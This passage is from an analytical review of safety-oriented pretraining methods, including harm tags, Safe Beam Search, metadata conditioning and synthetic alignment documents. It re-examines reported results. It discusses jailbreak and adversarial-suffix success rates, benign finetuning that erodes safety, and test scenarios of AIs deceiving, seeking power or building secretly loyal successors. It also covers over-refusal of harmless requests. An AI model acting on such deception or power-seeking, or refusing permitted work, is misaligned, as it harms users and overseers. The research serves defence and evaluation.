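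Safe Beam Search also takes a lot of compute. Ordinary beam search with k beams runs the model k times for each new token, and Safe Beam Search as written runs it k × N times. Sam and colleagues used 10 beams, so if N were also 10, each token would take 100 runs, compared with one for ordinary sampling.

### Two ways to use a tag

In the 2023 experiment, the developer put "good" in the prompt and sampled as usual, but SafeLM's developers never prompt with their tag for unsafe text. Conditional pretraining teaches a model p(x | good) directly, whereas Safe Beam Search starts from the two factors that Bayes' rule combines, p(x) and p(good | x). It takes p(x) from the model's ordinary predictions and uses the tag's probability as a guide to 1 − p(good | x). It doesn't multiply the two factors, so its output doesn't follow p(x | good).

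A "good" tag adds only one token and works with any decoding method, but a strong prompt can override it, as the lists of email addresses did in the 2023 attacks. Safe Beam Search checks the text at every token, so it can steer away from a continuation that turns harmful partway through. However, it requires the developer to control how the model generates text, because anyone who has the weights can switch to ordinary sampling.

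### Attack success before and after finetuning

Maini and colleagues measured attack success at three stages. They gave the base models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete, and gave the later models harmful requests from four public benchmarks. A separate language model judged the responses, whereas the 2023 study used its own scorers.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining, ordinary decoding | Safety pretraining, Safe Beam Search |
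|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction and safety tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After benign finetuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The paper summarises the first row as 44% for the standard base model and 11% for the SafeLM base model. The 11% depends on Safe Beam Search. With ordinary decoding, the SafeLM base model still completed 28.8% of the harmful texts.

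Right after safety tuning, all three models had an attack success rate near zero. The differences between them returned when Maini and colleagues finetuned the models on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. The standard model's rate rose from 1.6% to 38.8%, a factor of about 24, and the safety-pretrained model's rate with ordinary decoding rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. Maini and colleagues describe the standard model's rate as nearly quadrupling and that of the safety-pretrained models as rising only marginally, but neither description fits their numbers.

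Benign finetuning might be better described as taking each model most of the way back to its base rate. The standard model rose to 38.8%, against a base rate of 44.1%, and the other two rose to 23.0% and 8.3%, against base rates of 28.8% and 11.6%. The comparison is rough because the base models faced different prompts. On this reading, safety pretraining doesn't stop later training from undoing the safety tuning, but it makes the model safer when that happens.

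### What each change contributed

To separate the effects of the data, the group trained models on successively richer mixtures and measured each one after benign finetuning:

| Training text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% in the text, 23.0% in the figure |
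| Full method, with tag and Safe Beam Search | about 8% |

The two values for moral education come from the same experiment, and 23.0% is probably correct, since it also appears in the comparison across stages. The group credits moral education with the largest gain, but it reduced the rate by 2.1 points, or 5.1 using the more favourable figure, while the refusal dialogues reduced it by 8.5 points and the rewritten text by 10.2.

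Filtering made the results worse in this experiment, although it was one of the better methods in the 2023 study. Maini and colleagues think a model that never sees unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The two studies also measured different things. Removing insults from the training text should make a model less likely to produce them unprompted, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse a request. The 5-point rise comes from comparing one pretraining run with another, so part of it could be due to chance.

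The last step, from 23.0% to about 8%, is the only one that involves the tag, and it includes at least four changes:

- The model learned from unsafe text with tags in it. The mixtures in the earlier steps apparently left out the original unsafe pages, so this step also brought harmful text back into the corpus.
- Instruction tuning for the tagged models included some tagged examples of harmful responses, so that the models would keep associating the tag with harm.
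- Beam search replaced random sampling.
- The search discarded the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.

The paper has no result for ordinary beam search, so the contribution of the third change is unknown. It may not be negligible, because the judge had instructions to count vague or very short responses as harmless, and beam search tends to produce shorter and more repetitive text than sampling does. Another useful control would apply the same search to an untagged model and rank the candidates with the group's safety classifier. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from checking the text during generation, and the tag would only be a convenient way to do it.

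The steps may also depend on one another. Safe Beam Search can only choose among continuations to which the model assigns high probability, and the refusal data should make refusals more probable, so the same search might achieve less on a model trained on raw text. The split into two halves therefore applies to this order of steps and might differ in another order.

The released models also suggest that the tag is an optional addition. The instructions for locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, the group's published chat model, load a checkpoint whose name includes rewriting, refusals and moral education but not the tag. Other versions listed in locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining* have names containing "metadata", the group's word for the tag. A person who downloads the chat model therefore probably gets the version without the tag, which had an attack success rate of 23.0%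 after benign finetuning.

### Tags in pretraining or only in finetuning

Maini and colleagues also compared adding the tags during pretraining with introducing them in instruction tuning. After benign finetuning, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time on the model pretrained with tags and about 30% on the other. They concluded that a model has to learn the association between the tag and unsafe text early for it to survive later training.

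The two models probably differ in more than when the tags were added. The second had standard pretraining on raw text. The first seems to be the full method, since its figure is the same. If so, it was also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education, and each model needs its own baseline. Late tags reduced the rate from 38.8% to about 30%, or by roughly a quarter, and early tags reduced it from 23.0% to about 8%, or by roughly two thirds. Early tags still reduced the rate more, but the advantage is much smaller than 8% against 30% suggests.

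A model trained on tagged raw text from the start would settle the matter. The group seems to have trained one, because locuslab's list includes a base model whose name includes "all_raw", "meta" and the full 600-billion-token count.

Sam and colleagues tested timing more directly. They trained the same kind of model with the full set of interventions from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never, using only safe text until the interventions began. With Safe Beam Search, which uses the tag during decoding, starting at the beginning gave the lowest attack success in the base models, after instruction tuning and after benign finetuning. With ordinary sampling, which doesn't use the tag, starting after 20% or 60% generally did best.

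It also disappeared under a stronger attack, which used an automated search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Against this attack, Safe Beam Search was most robust when the interventions began after 20% or 60% of training, and the timing made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling.

Models that were given tagged text earlier also saw more of it, the same problem as in the 2023 comparison of early and late tags. Sam and colleagues reply that more intervention data did not consistently make models safer. That is a fair answer for ordinary sampling but a weaker one for Safe Beam Search, where the model with the most tagged text did best in three of the four tests. Sam and colleagues' models also learned only from safe text before the switch, whereas Korbak and colleagues' late starts followed training on unsafe text without tags.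 The results are therefore little evidence on whether tags can correct unsafe habits that a model has already learned.

The model's internal activations provide the clearest evidence that the tag itself changes the model. Sam and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on these activations to tell safe text from unsafe. Without tags, an earlier start improved the classifier slightly. With tags the improvement was larger, and using tags from the start gave the best separation. But they labelled the test examples with scores from GPT-4o-mini, and the tags are also based on its judgements. The result therefore shows that the model learned GPT-4o-mini's distinction well, which Safe Beam Search needs, but it doesn't show that the distinction is a good one.

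### Refusing harmless requests

A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. *Safety Pretraining* acknowledges "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in its introduction, but reports no apparent loss of helpfulness in its results section, where a figure caption says that safety pretraining maintains or improves it. The figure is based on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, with GPT-4o-mini judging whether the model complied with each. It compares standard and safety pretraining but doesn't include Safe Beam Search, so it doesn't cover the configuration that produced the 8% attack success rate.

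Sam and colleagues tested both kinds of decoding on harmless requests. With sampling, interventions from the start or after 20% of training slightly increased compliance. With Safe Beam Search, the earlier starts led to modestly more refusals, but more of the remaining answers were helpful. The test also had a separate category for responses that stop because the model produces the tag. A developer could replace these responses with a standard refusal. The two statements in *Safety Pretraining* may therefore both be right, and the extra refusals may come mainly from the search.

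### What the benchmarks cover

In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Maini and colleagues report "no performance degradation on general tasks". Their benchmark table supports this claim for the changes to the training text. Average accuracy on nine tests was 42.8% with raw text, 42.7% with only the safest text, 43.5% after adding rewritten pages, and 42.9% after also adding refusals and moral education. The table has no results for a tagged model or for Safe Beam Search.

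The average also includes two tests that could hardly have detected a loss, because scores on them were already close to chance and couldn't fall much further. All four models scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, a broad exam with four choices per question, where guessing gives 25%. They scored about 20% on a commonsense test with five choices, which is no better than guessing.

The results for factual knowledge don't support the argument for rewriting. The group warned that training only on safe text risks a significant loss of factual coverage, which rewriting was supposed to prevent. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, accuracy was 35.2% with raw text, 34.6% with only the safest text, and 33.0% once the rewritten pages were added. The differences are small and the table gives no margins of error, but the rewritten pages could lower accuracy if they leave out names and dates.

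The better evidence on tagged models again comes from Sam and colleagues, whose full set of interventions included the tag. They found little loss of general ability and slightly better average results when the interventions started earlier, which they attribute to the quality of the synthetic text.

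## Source and quality tags, and their effect on capability

Tagging might make a model less capable, even if it also makes it safer. The 2023 benchmarks showed little loss on ordinary text and some on code, but they covered only models with 124 million parameters, and the benchmark table for SafeLM left out the tagged model. Other groups have since trained models of up to 12 billion parameters on pretraining text tagged by source, topic or quality, and measured their general ability. These tags don't indicate whether text is harmful, but the training procedure is nearly the same, so the results can show whether tagging itself reduces capability.

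### Web addresses, then a cooldown

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, researchers at Princeton University added a line above each document with the domain name of its website, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", for the first 90% of training. They didn't train the model to predict this line, because doing so slightly lowered benchmark scores in early experiments. For the last 10%, the cooldown, they continued the same learning rate schedule on new documents without this line. They called the method MeCo, for metadata conditioning then cooldown.

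The cooldown is there because people usually prompt a model without an address. The group compared four ways of training a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens, and tested all four without addresses:

| Training text | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 |
| Addresses on all of it | 50.3 |
| Addresses on 90%, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| Addresses on the first 90%, then none (MeCo) | 56.7 |

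A model trained only on tagged text lost more than five points. Most of the recovery came from including some untagged text, and putting it at the end added only 0.3 points. A cooldown of 20% worked equally well, and one of 30% worked slightly worse.

The technique doesn't carry over directly to a harm tag. A model that finishes training on untagged web pages learns to continue untagged prompts with the usual mixture of web text, including insults. The developer would still have to put the "good" tag in every prompt or limit the cooldown to text that had passed the scorer.

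The claim that MeCo needs 33% less data is based on a comparison with a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens, which matched MeCo's average score of 56.7. MeCo averaged 1.0 point more than a standard model with equal training, but did worse on three of the ten tests, and two others, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, account for 85% of the net gain. MeCo was also worse than the longer-trained model at predicting unseen text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the standard model with equal training and 12.9 for the longer-trained one.

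The group ran each experiment only once. To estimate chance variation, they repeated the last tenth of the standard run on different text and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but this leaves out most of the variation between complete runs. The average rose in every comparison, by 0.2 to 1.0 points across four model sizes and by 0.8 to 1.1 points across three text collections, which is more reassuring. This consistent direction matters more than the exact speed-up for judging whether there is a capability penalty.

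The addresses don't need to mean anything. Replacing each one with a random string left the average at 56.7, so the benefit seems to come from marking which documents belong together.

The MeCo researchers also tested whether starting a prompt with a web address could reduce harmful output. They scored each model's output with Detoxify, as Korbak and colleagues had. Wikipedia's address lowered the average toxicity of both the standard model and the MeCo model, and the MeCo model had the lower score. The researchers describe this score as several times lower than the standard model's without an address. The MeCo model therefore still responded to addresses after a cooldown on text without them.

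This test was fairer than the 2023 test in one respect, because the tagging didn't use Detoxify. But Wikipedia's address changes the subject and style of the output as well as its toxicity. A model writing encyclopedia articles will rarely produce insults, but it also won't give a user the short story they asked for. The samples also began with the address alone, so the test doesn't show how well the address would reduce toxicity when the prompt is hostile.

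### Fine and coarse tags

Two studies from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, appear to disagree about quality scores. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They tagged 90% of the text and mixed in the untagged 10% throughout training. With full web addresses as tags, the model matched the final benchmark average of standard pretraining after 60 billion tokens. Quality scores and labels for topic and format did not speed up training. MeCo didn't either, and its benchmark average of 46.7 was the same as that of standard pretraining. Fan and colleagues suggest that differences in data, models or evaluation software could explain why they failed to reproduce MeCo's advantage.

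Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, kept the set-up and made the tags finer. The quality score is a classifier's estimate of a page's educational value, from 0 to 5. The earlier study had rounded it to a whole number, and since FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that round to 3 or more, the tag had just three values. The new version kept one decimal place. For topic and format, a language model wrote free descriptions in place of labels from a fixed list. The averages below come from tests without a tag in the prompt:

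| Tag in front of the document | Possible values | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7 |
| Quality score, rounded | 3 | 46.6 |
| Quality score, one decimal place | about 26 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 576 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | no limit | 47.3 |
| Full web address | no limit | 47.7 |
| Five identical tokens on every document | 1 | 47.1 |

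With the finer quality score, the model matched the 100-billion-token baseline after 60 billion tokens, as it did with full addresses. The saving sounds large because benchmark scores rise slowly at this stage, with the last 40 billion tokens adding only about 0.6 points.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Their results for rounded scores are identical on every benchmark, so those results probably come from the same training run rather than a replication.

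Fan, Hashemi and colleagues conclude that tags have to be fine-grained to speed up training. A "good" or "bad" mark on a whole document is coarser than any informative tag they tried, so by their account it should bring no speed-up. But the number of values can't be the whole explanation, because a tag with 576 values brought no speed-up and one with about 26 did. The result in the last row is also hard to explain this way. Five tokens that were the same on every document, and so carried no information about it, produced about two thirds of the gain from the finer quality score. The 2023 experiment is not quite comparable, because it marked every sentence. A document with 30 sentences had 30 marks, which together can distinguish far more documents than a score with three values.

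A developer interested in safety could accept tags that bring no speed-up, as long as they don't reduce capability. The rounded score lowered performance by 0.1 points in the table, where the prompts contained five worked examples, and by 0.9 points without examples. In both settings, the model did about four points worse on CommonsenseQA, but most of that loss disappeared when the prompt included "Quality Score: 5". The losses could be chance, since this was a single run, but they do suggest testing a tagged model with its tag.

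The position of the tag may also matter. When Fan, Hashemi and colleagues put the rounded score after the document and trained the model to predict it, the average rose to 47.1. The finer score produced almost no gain in that position. SafeLM's tag is more like the rounded score placed after the text, since the model also learned to predict the tag.

### Tags for control

Topic labels from the fixed list didn't speed up training, but they did steer the output, and Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also found a way to strengthen their effect. For each possible next token, the model computes a score (a logit), which they did once with the tag and once without. They then used

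score = score without tag + γ · (score with tag − score without tag)

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and a larger γ amplifies the tag's effect. In principle, a larger γ could strengthen a "good" tag that a hostile prompt would otherwise override. It can also make the model less accurate. With the tag for a personal blog about fashion and γ = 2, the model generated text attributing Julius Caesar's assassination to his taste in makeup.

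LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets and models, designed its tags mainly to control a model's output. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, proposed putting descriptive tags and a short synopsis before every training example. He argued that users and auditors could read such tags, whereas the reward models behind most chatbots are secret. The project released a labelling model and three tagged models with 3, 7 and 20 billion parameters. Despite the project's name, all three were existing base models given relatively little further training, about 4 billion tokens for the smaller two and 1.2 billion for the largest. Rallio demonstrated a helpful and an unhelpful chatbot made with different tags but published no benchmark scores, so the project provides no evidence about capability.

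### Quality labels in larger models

The strongest results for a coarse tag come from NVIDIA. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents for style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and combined the ratings into one of five labels from "low" to "high". They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on roughly 100 billion tokens and labelled only the mathematics and code, about 15% of the data. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7, with most of the gain in mathematics and code.

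This gain depends on including the label in the prompt. In a related experiment that continued the training of an existing model, the labelled model did about as well as an ordinary one when the prompt had no label. Cui and colleagues also tested the ordinary model with the same labels in its prompts, so the prompt alone can't explain the gain. Needing a label is not a problem for conditional pretraining, because the developer always supplies one.

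Their results don't necessarily contradict EPFL's. The EPFL benchmark averages come mainly from prompts without tags, and adding "Quality Score: 5" raised the average only from 46.6 to 47.0. But FineWeb-Edu already excluded low-scoring pages, so its quality tag could only separate good pages from better ones. Cui and colleagues give a similar explanation for their smaller gains in supervised finetuning, where the data was already heavily curated.

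The evidence from longer training is mixed. Cui and colleagues started with a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 18 trillion tokens and trained it further on a mathematics collection. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 78.3% without labels and to 87.5% with them. The paper correctly presents this as an improvement over ordinary training, but accuracy still fell with labels. With further training on code, the labelled model scored 10.3 points higher than the unlabelled one on HumanEval and 4.7 points lower on MBPP, both of which are sets of programming problems.

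Cui and colleagues saw gains on both coding tests when they trained from scratch, which suggests that tags in general do not cause the loss in coding ability that Korbak and colleagues found. However, Cui and colleagues used one label per document, while the 2023 models were trained on code with a tag before almost every line.

### Short prompts

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) used artificial languages, because it is hard to tell from real text why a tag helps or hurts. A program generated each sequence from a grammar with five levels, picking one of two sets of rules at random at each level, which gave 32 possible grammars. Each tag revealed the choice at one level, so a sequence could have up to five tags. Half of the training sequences had tags.

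After training, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a sequence, without tags, and checked whether it could complete the sequence grammatically:

| Tags in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

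With three or five tags, the models failed almost completely on the shortest prompts in the table, but roughly matched or beat the untagged model on prompts of 25 tokens or more. Average prediction loss on untagged text was nearly the same for all the models, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the problem.

Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the prediction into two parts. For a prompt x, a continuation y and the possible tags j,

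p(y | x) = the sum over all j of p(y | x, j) · p(j | x)

The first factor is the probability of the continuation when the tags are known, and the second is the probability of the tags given the prompt. Training with tags gives the model practice at predicting the continuation but less practice at inferring the tags, because they are already supplied. When a long prompt makes the tags easy to infer, the model benefits from its better knowledge of each grammar, but a short prompt gives it too little evidence to infer them. To check this, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the rule choices from the models' internal activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models with three or five tags, but after 50 to 100 tokens the gap in accuracy to the untagged model had largely closed.

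The EPFL results fit this explanation, since full addresses improved scores by 1.1 points with five examples in the prompt and by only 0.2 points without examples.

For a good/bad tag, the row with one tag is the most relevant, and it shows little sign of harm. (The result for five tokens is uncertain, with a reported spread of 16 points.) The problem arises only when the prompt has no tag. Unlike the models from Higuchi and colleagues and the groups at Princeton and EPFL, the 2023 models and SafeLM were trained to predict the tags placed in front of text, which is practice at the factor that gets worse here. However, only about 1% of sentences in the 2023 experiment had no tag, compared with half of the sequences in this one, so a prompt without a tag would have been much less familiar to the 2023 models.

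### From quality to harm

These studies give little reason to think that tags themselves make a model less capable, as long as training includes some untagged text or the prompt includes the tag. They are much weaker evidence about tags for harm, because a model's capability when prompted with a tag depends on what kind of text carried that tag in training. On CommonsenseQA, the MeCo model scored 54.7% without an address or worked examples, 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after the address of the message board 4chan. Cui and colleagues' "high" label marks accurate and expert writing, so prompting with it should improve the answers.

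A "good" tag for harmlessness marks inoffensive text, whether it is well informed or empty. With a threshold as strict as the one in the 2023 toxicity task, the "good" text could easily be simpler than the rest, because medical or historical writing might fail a harm scorer more often than small talk. A developer could check for this before training by comparing the quality scores of the "good" and "bad" text. Adding a second tag for quality might compensate, but it could also reduce capability. When Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi combined full addresses with rounded quality scores, the average fell to 46.1, below standard pretraining.

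Another limit is that most of these studies used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and few followed them through later training. Cui and colleagues followed theirs through supervised finetuning, with the label in the system message, and found average gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points, but they did not report results after reinforcement learning.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) describes a much larger open model trained with source tags. It has 196 billion parameters, with 11 billion active per token, and was pretrained on 17.2 trillion tokens of text. The developers put metadata such as content type, language, domain and source in front of documents. The finished model is competitive with larger ones on mathematics, code and knowledge, so the tags can't have done great damage, but we can't tell from a single model whether it would have been better without them. StepFun instead used its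 quality scores for web pages to select data, discarding the two lowest of five tiers and sampling more often from the highest.

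## Later methods that add text instead of tags

Tags seem to reduce capability only slightly, but several groups that worked on safety in pretraining in 2026 instead mixed in documents or comments that describe or demonstrate the behaviour they wanted. SafeLM's developers had already added such text alongside their tag. In the newer studies, the added text usually made up only around 1% of the corpus, so the approach depends on the model generalising from it.

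### Documents about well-behaved AI

Web text contains a lot about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, from science fiction to safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to behave that way as an AI assistant, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

The researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion midtraining tokens. One version used the unmodified text. For another, they removed everything that a keyword list flagged as related to AI or hostile machines, roughly 9% of the data, and repeated other documents to replace it. The last two kept the original text and added about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

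The documents were based on the test questions. The group had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions from articles, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and transcripts, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents imitate news reports, research papers, lectures and stories. The 1,503 questions based on textbooks had no matching documents and served as a held-out test.

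The table gives the share of misaligned choices by the base models:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Negative documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive documents added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the baseline chose the aligned action only slightly more often than not. The negative documents moved the model to about the level of guessing on one set of questions and had no effect on the other, which is weak evidence that they do harm. The filtering result supports the hypothesis better. The positive documents had by far the largest effect, which also carried over to the held-out questions.

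All four models then had the same post-training. They were trained on about 2.15 million example conversations, then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When the system prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with positive documents chose it 9% of the time.

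The baseline's post-training was probably a weak alternative, because its safety examples dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test is about deception, power-seeking and similar risks. With the same system prompt, two open models of about the same size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, made misaligned choices 8% and 13% of the time without any of these documents. Those models also do much better on general benchmarks, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that a model can reach a similar rate in other ways.

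Surprisingly, the model trained with negative documents also did better than the baseline after post-training, at 21%. Tice and colleagues, citing earlier work, suggest that post-training can correct behaviour more easily when the model has already learned to represent it. Conditional pretraining relies on a similar idea when it keeps low-scoring text in the corpus.

### How closely the documents match the test

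The documents describe the same dilemmas as the questions, and the paper acknowledges that this similarity may be the main reason they worked so well. The held-out questions only partly address this concern. They had no matching documents, but the same model wrote them in the same format as the other questions and about many of the same risks.

In a more informative experiment, the group's midtraining data included stories in which an AI character behaves admirably, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories lowered the misalignment rate much less than the targeted documents did. The researchers point out that many of the tokens in stories describe plot and scenery, so this doesn't prove that similarity was the cause. On personality questionnaires, the targeted documents reduced some manipulative traits but changed little else, and post-training removed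 most of that difference.

The multiple-choice format is another limit. Each question offers two options, and the test records which one the model picks. The model never has to identify a chance to deceive someone or carry out a plan, and models of this size couldn't do so reliably anyway. The test therefore measures what the model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which may differ from what the model does in a long task with tools.

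To see whether the effect would last, the group finetuned the models on about 730 million more tokens of harmless coding and multiple-choice data. The misalignment rates hardly changed. The baseline's rate hardly changed either, so the test doesn't show that the documents give the kind of protection against benign finetuning that SafeLM's developers reported.

According to the paper, the capability penalty was at most 4 points, with average accuracy on seven benchmarks falling from 49% to 45%. Some benchmarks fell further. Accuracy dropped from 85% to 74% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, while instruction following stayed at 62%. A model trained on filtered text plus the same documents scored 84% on ARC Easy and 66% on PIQA but lost 11 points on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Some of these differences are probably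 due to chance, since there was only one run per model.

### Midtraining as a cheaper place to intervene

Tice and colleagues also trained models that had positive documents only near the end. One had them throughout midtraining. Another had them after midtraining, in a further billion tokens of which they made up half. The misalignment rates below are for the questions with matching documents:

| When the model had positive documents | Tokens of documents | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, helpful-honest-harmless prompt |
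|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Among the base models, adding the documents later in training had a larger effect. After post-training, including them throughout worked best, but the model given a tenth as many at the very end came close. Documents added only in midtraining lost more of their effect, though with the system prompt they still achieved about 80% of the reduction. Both late versions averaged 47% on the benchmarks, two points above the version with documents throughout. However, their MMLU scores fell from 53% to 47%.

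Negative documents also had a stronger effect when they were added late in training. Adding them during midtraining raised the base model's misalignment rate to 67%, and adding them after midtraining raised it to 74%. Both rates stayed above 40% after post-training. This is much better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment than the 51% in the main experiment. It doesn't explain why the model trained with negative documents throughout ended up safer than the baseline, and the group has no clear explanation either.

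Adding the documents late in training lets a frontier developer test a new mixture on an existing model instead of starting pretraining again. A full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or about $35,000 at the price the group assumed. Midtraining used 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, so repeating only that stage would cost roughly a tenth as much. Tags looked less suited to this in 2023, when adding them late never worked as well as having them from the start.

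### Reflections in the assistant's voice

The documents in that study describe AI systems mostly from the outside. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, instead added short comments in the voice of the assistant they wanted. The group, based mainly at EPFL, prepared a corpus of 500 billion tokens in five steps:

1. Score every document from 0 to 5 for harmfulness with the SafeLM group's classifier.
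2. Select all documents with a score of 3 or more, and a random sample of safer ones with the same total number of tokens. Together these came to 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus.
3. Pick a random point in each selected document and give a language model the text up to that point, along with a constitution, a list of 35 principles on matters such as dignity, honesty and harm.
4. Have that model write a first-person reflection on the text, citing any relevant principles by number.
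5. Insert the reflection at the chosen point, after a special token that will later open each of the assistant's turns in a conversation.

A reflection on a page that mocks a disabled neighbour, for example, might object to the contempt and cite the principle on dignity. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. The group included safe documents so that the model wouldn't associate the assistant only with harmful material.

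The model learned to predict both the document and the reflection, but not the special token. The researchers also changed the attention mechanism so that the model could not use the reflection when predicting the rest of the document.

### Whether this is conditional pretraining

The method resembles conditional pretraining with a sentence in place of a tag, but the training objective is different. For a document x with n tokens, a reflection r after the first k of them, and the special token a, it is

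L(x, r) = log p(x₁, …, xₙ) + log p(r | x₁, …, xₖ, a)

The first part is the standard pretraining objective. If a document contains an insult, the model learns to predict it without any label before it. Conditional pretraining changes this part.

The second part is closer to conditional pretraining because the developer later puts the same token in the prompt. But the token only introduces text that another model was instructed to write. It works like a "good" tag for a small synthetic corpus, and there is no matching "bad" tag. The scorer only selects which documents get a comment.

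As a result, scoring errors do less damage. If the scorer misses an insult, the document goes without a reflection, whereas with good/bad tags the insult would become an example of good text. The quality of the assistant's text depends instead on the constitution and the model that writes the reflections.

A reflection is also like SafeLM's tag in that both give a judgement on the preceding text, but the reflection puts the judgement into words and gives reasons. Its content and voice both seem to matter. In smaller models, third-person comments or plain summaries did little to make the model follow the constitution. Leaving harmful documents out of the training loss, so that the model saw them but didn't learn to predict them, also removed most of the benefit. This is a single experiment, but it supports the view that a model can make use of harmful text if something in the training separates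 that text from the behaviour the developer wants.

### What the reflections changed

Minder and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At each size, they compared a standard model, a model trained without the harmful documents, and models trained with reflections throughout pretraining, only in midtraining, or in both. They then gave every model the same supervised finetuning on 300,000 conversations whose answers followed the constitution.

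The comparison of early and late reflections is better controlled than the 2023 comparison of early and late tags, because the late model learned from the same reflections as the early one. For the late model, the group reintroduced all the selected documents in midtraining and computed the loss only on the reflections.

One test used moral dilemmas from an existing benchmark, in which an AI can choose a risky action such as deceiving someone or seeking power. In the larger models, reflections throughout pretraining reduced risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with the standard model and by 19 compared with reflections in midtraining alone, so reflections in midtraining alone had no benefit on this test. In the smaller models, the same differences were only about 2 and 4 points. On the harder questions in a test of the constitution, the advantage of early over late reflections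 grew from about 7 points in the smaller models to 14 in the larger ones.

The results differed for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. All the models trained with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the standard model. Those with reflections in midtraining did at least as well as those with reflections throughout pretraining but not in midtraining.

The group concludes that the advantage of starting early grows with the pretraining budget. They tested only two sizes, changed parameters and tokens together, and did not repeat any runs, so the result is more a reason to test larger models than a trend to extrapolate. The dilemmas and the constitution test are also multiple-choice. When asked for a letter, the finetuned models picked the first option about 95% of the time, so the researchers rotated the options and compared probabilities. They did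 this partly because the models often hedged or refused when they answered freely. The dilemmas are still stronger evidence of generalisation than the held-out questions in *Alignment Pretraining*, because nobody wrote the reflections with the dilemmas in mind.

The gain on the dilemmas also depended on post-training, appearing only when the finetuning answers had the same style and values as the reflections. With ordinary answers to the same questions, most of the extra gain from early reflections disappeared. The researchers call this link persona binding. None of their models were trained with reinforcement learning, and they list whether the link would survive it as an open problem.

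After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, attack success on direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% for all the models, and early reflections gave no clear protection. SafeLM's developers reported a better result after benign finetuning. When the group mixed 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data, the rate returned to about 2% for every model, including the standard one. The early models kept their lead on the dilemmas and the constitution test.

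Minder and colleagues also tested SafeLM independently. The published SafeLM chat model resisted jailbreaks better than the small models with reflections, but it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, while those models refused 13.6% to 17.2%. When Minder and colleagues finetuned SafeLM's base model on their own conversations, it refused only 17.3% of harmless requests, but jailbreaks succeeded more often. Some of the chat model's robustness therefore came from its post-training and from a general tendency to refuse.

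### The last text before post-training

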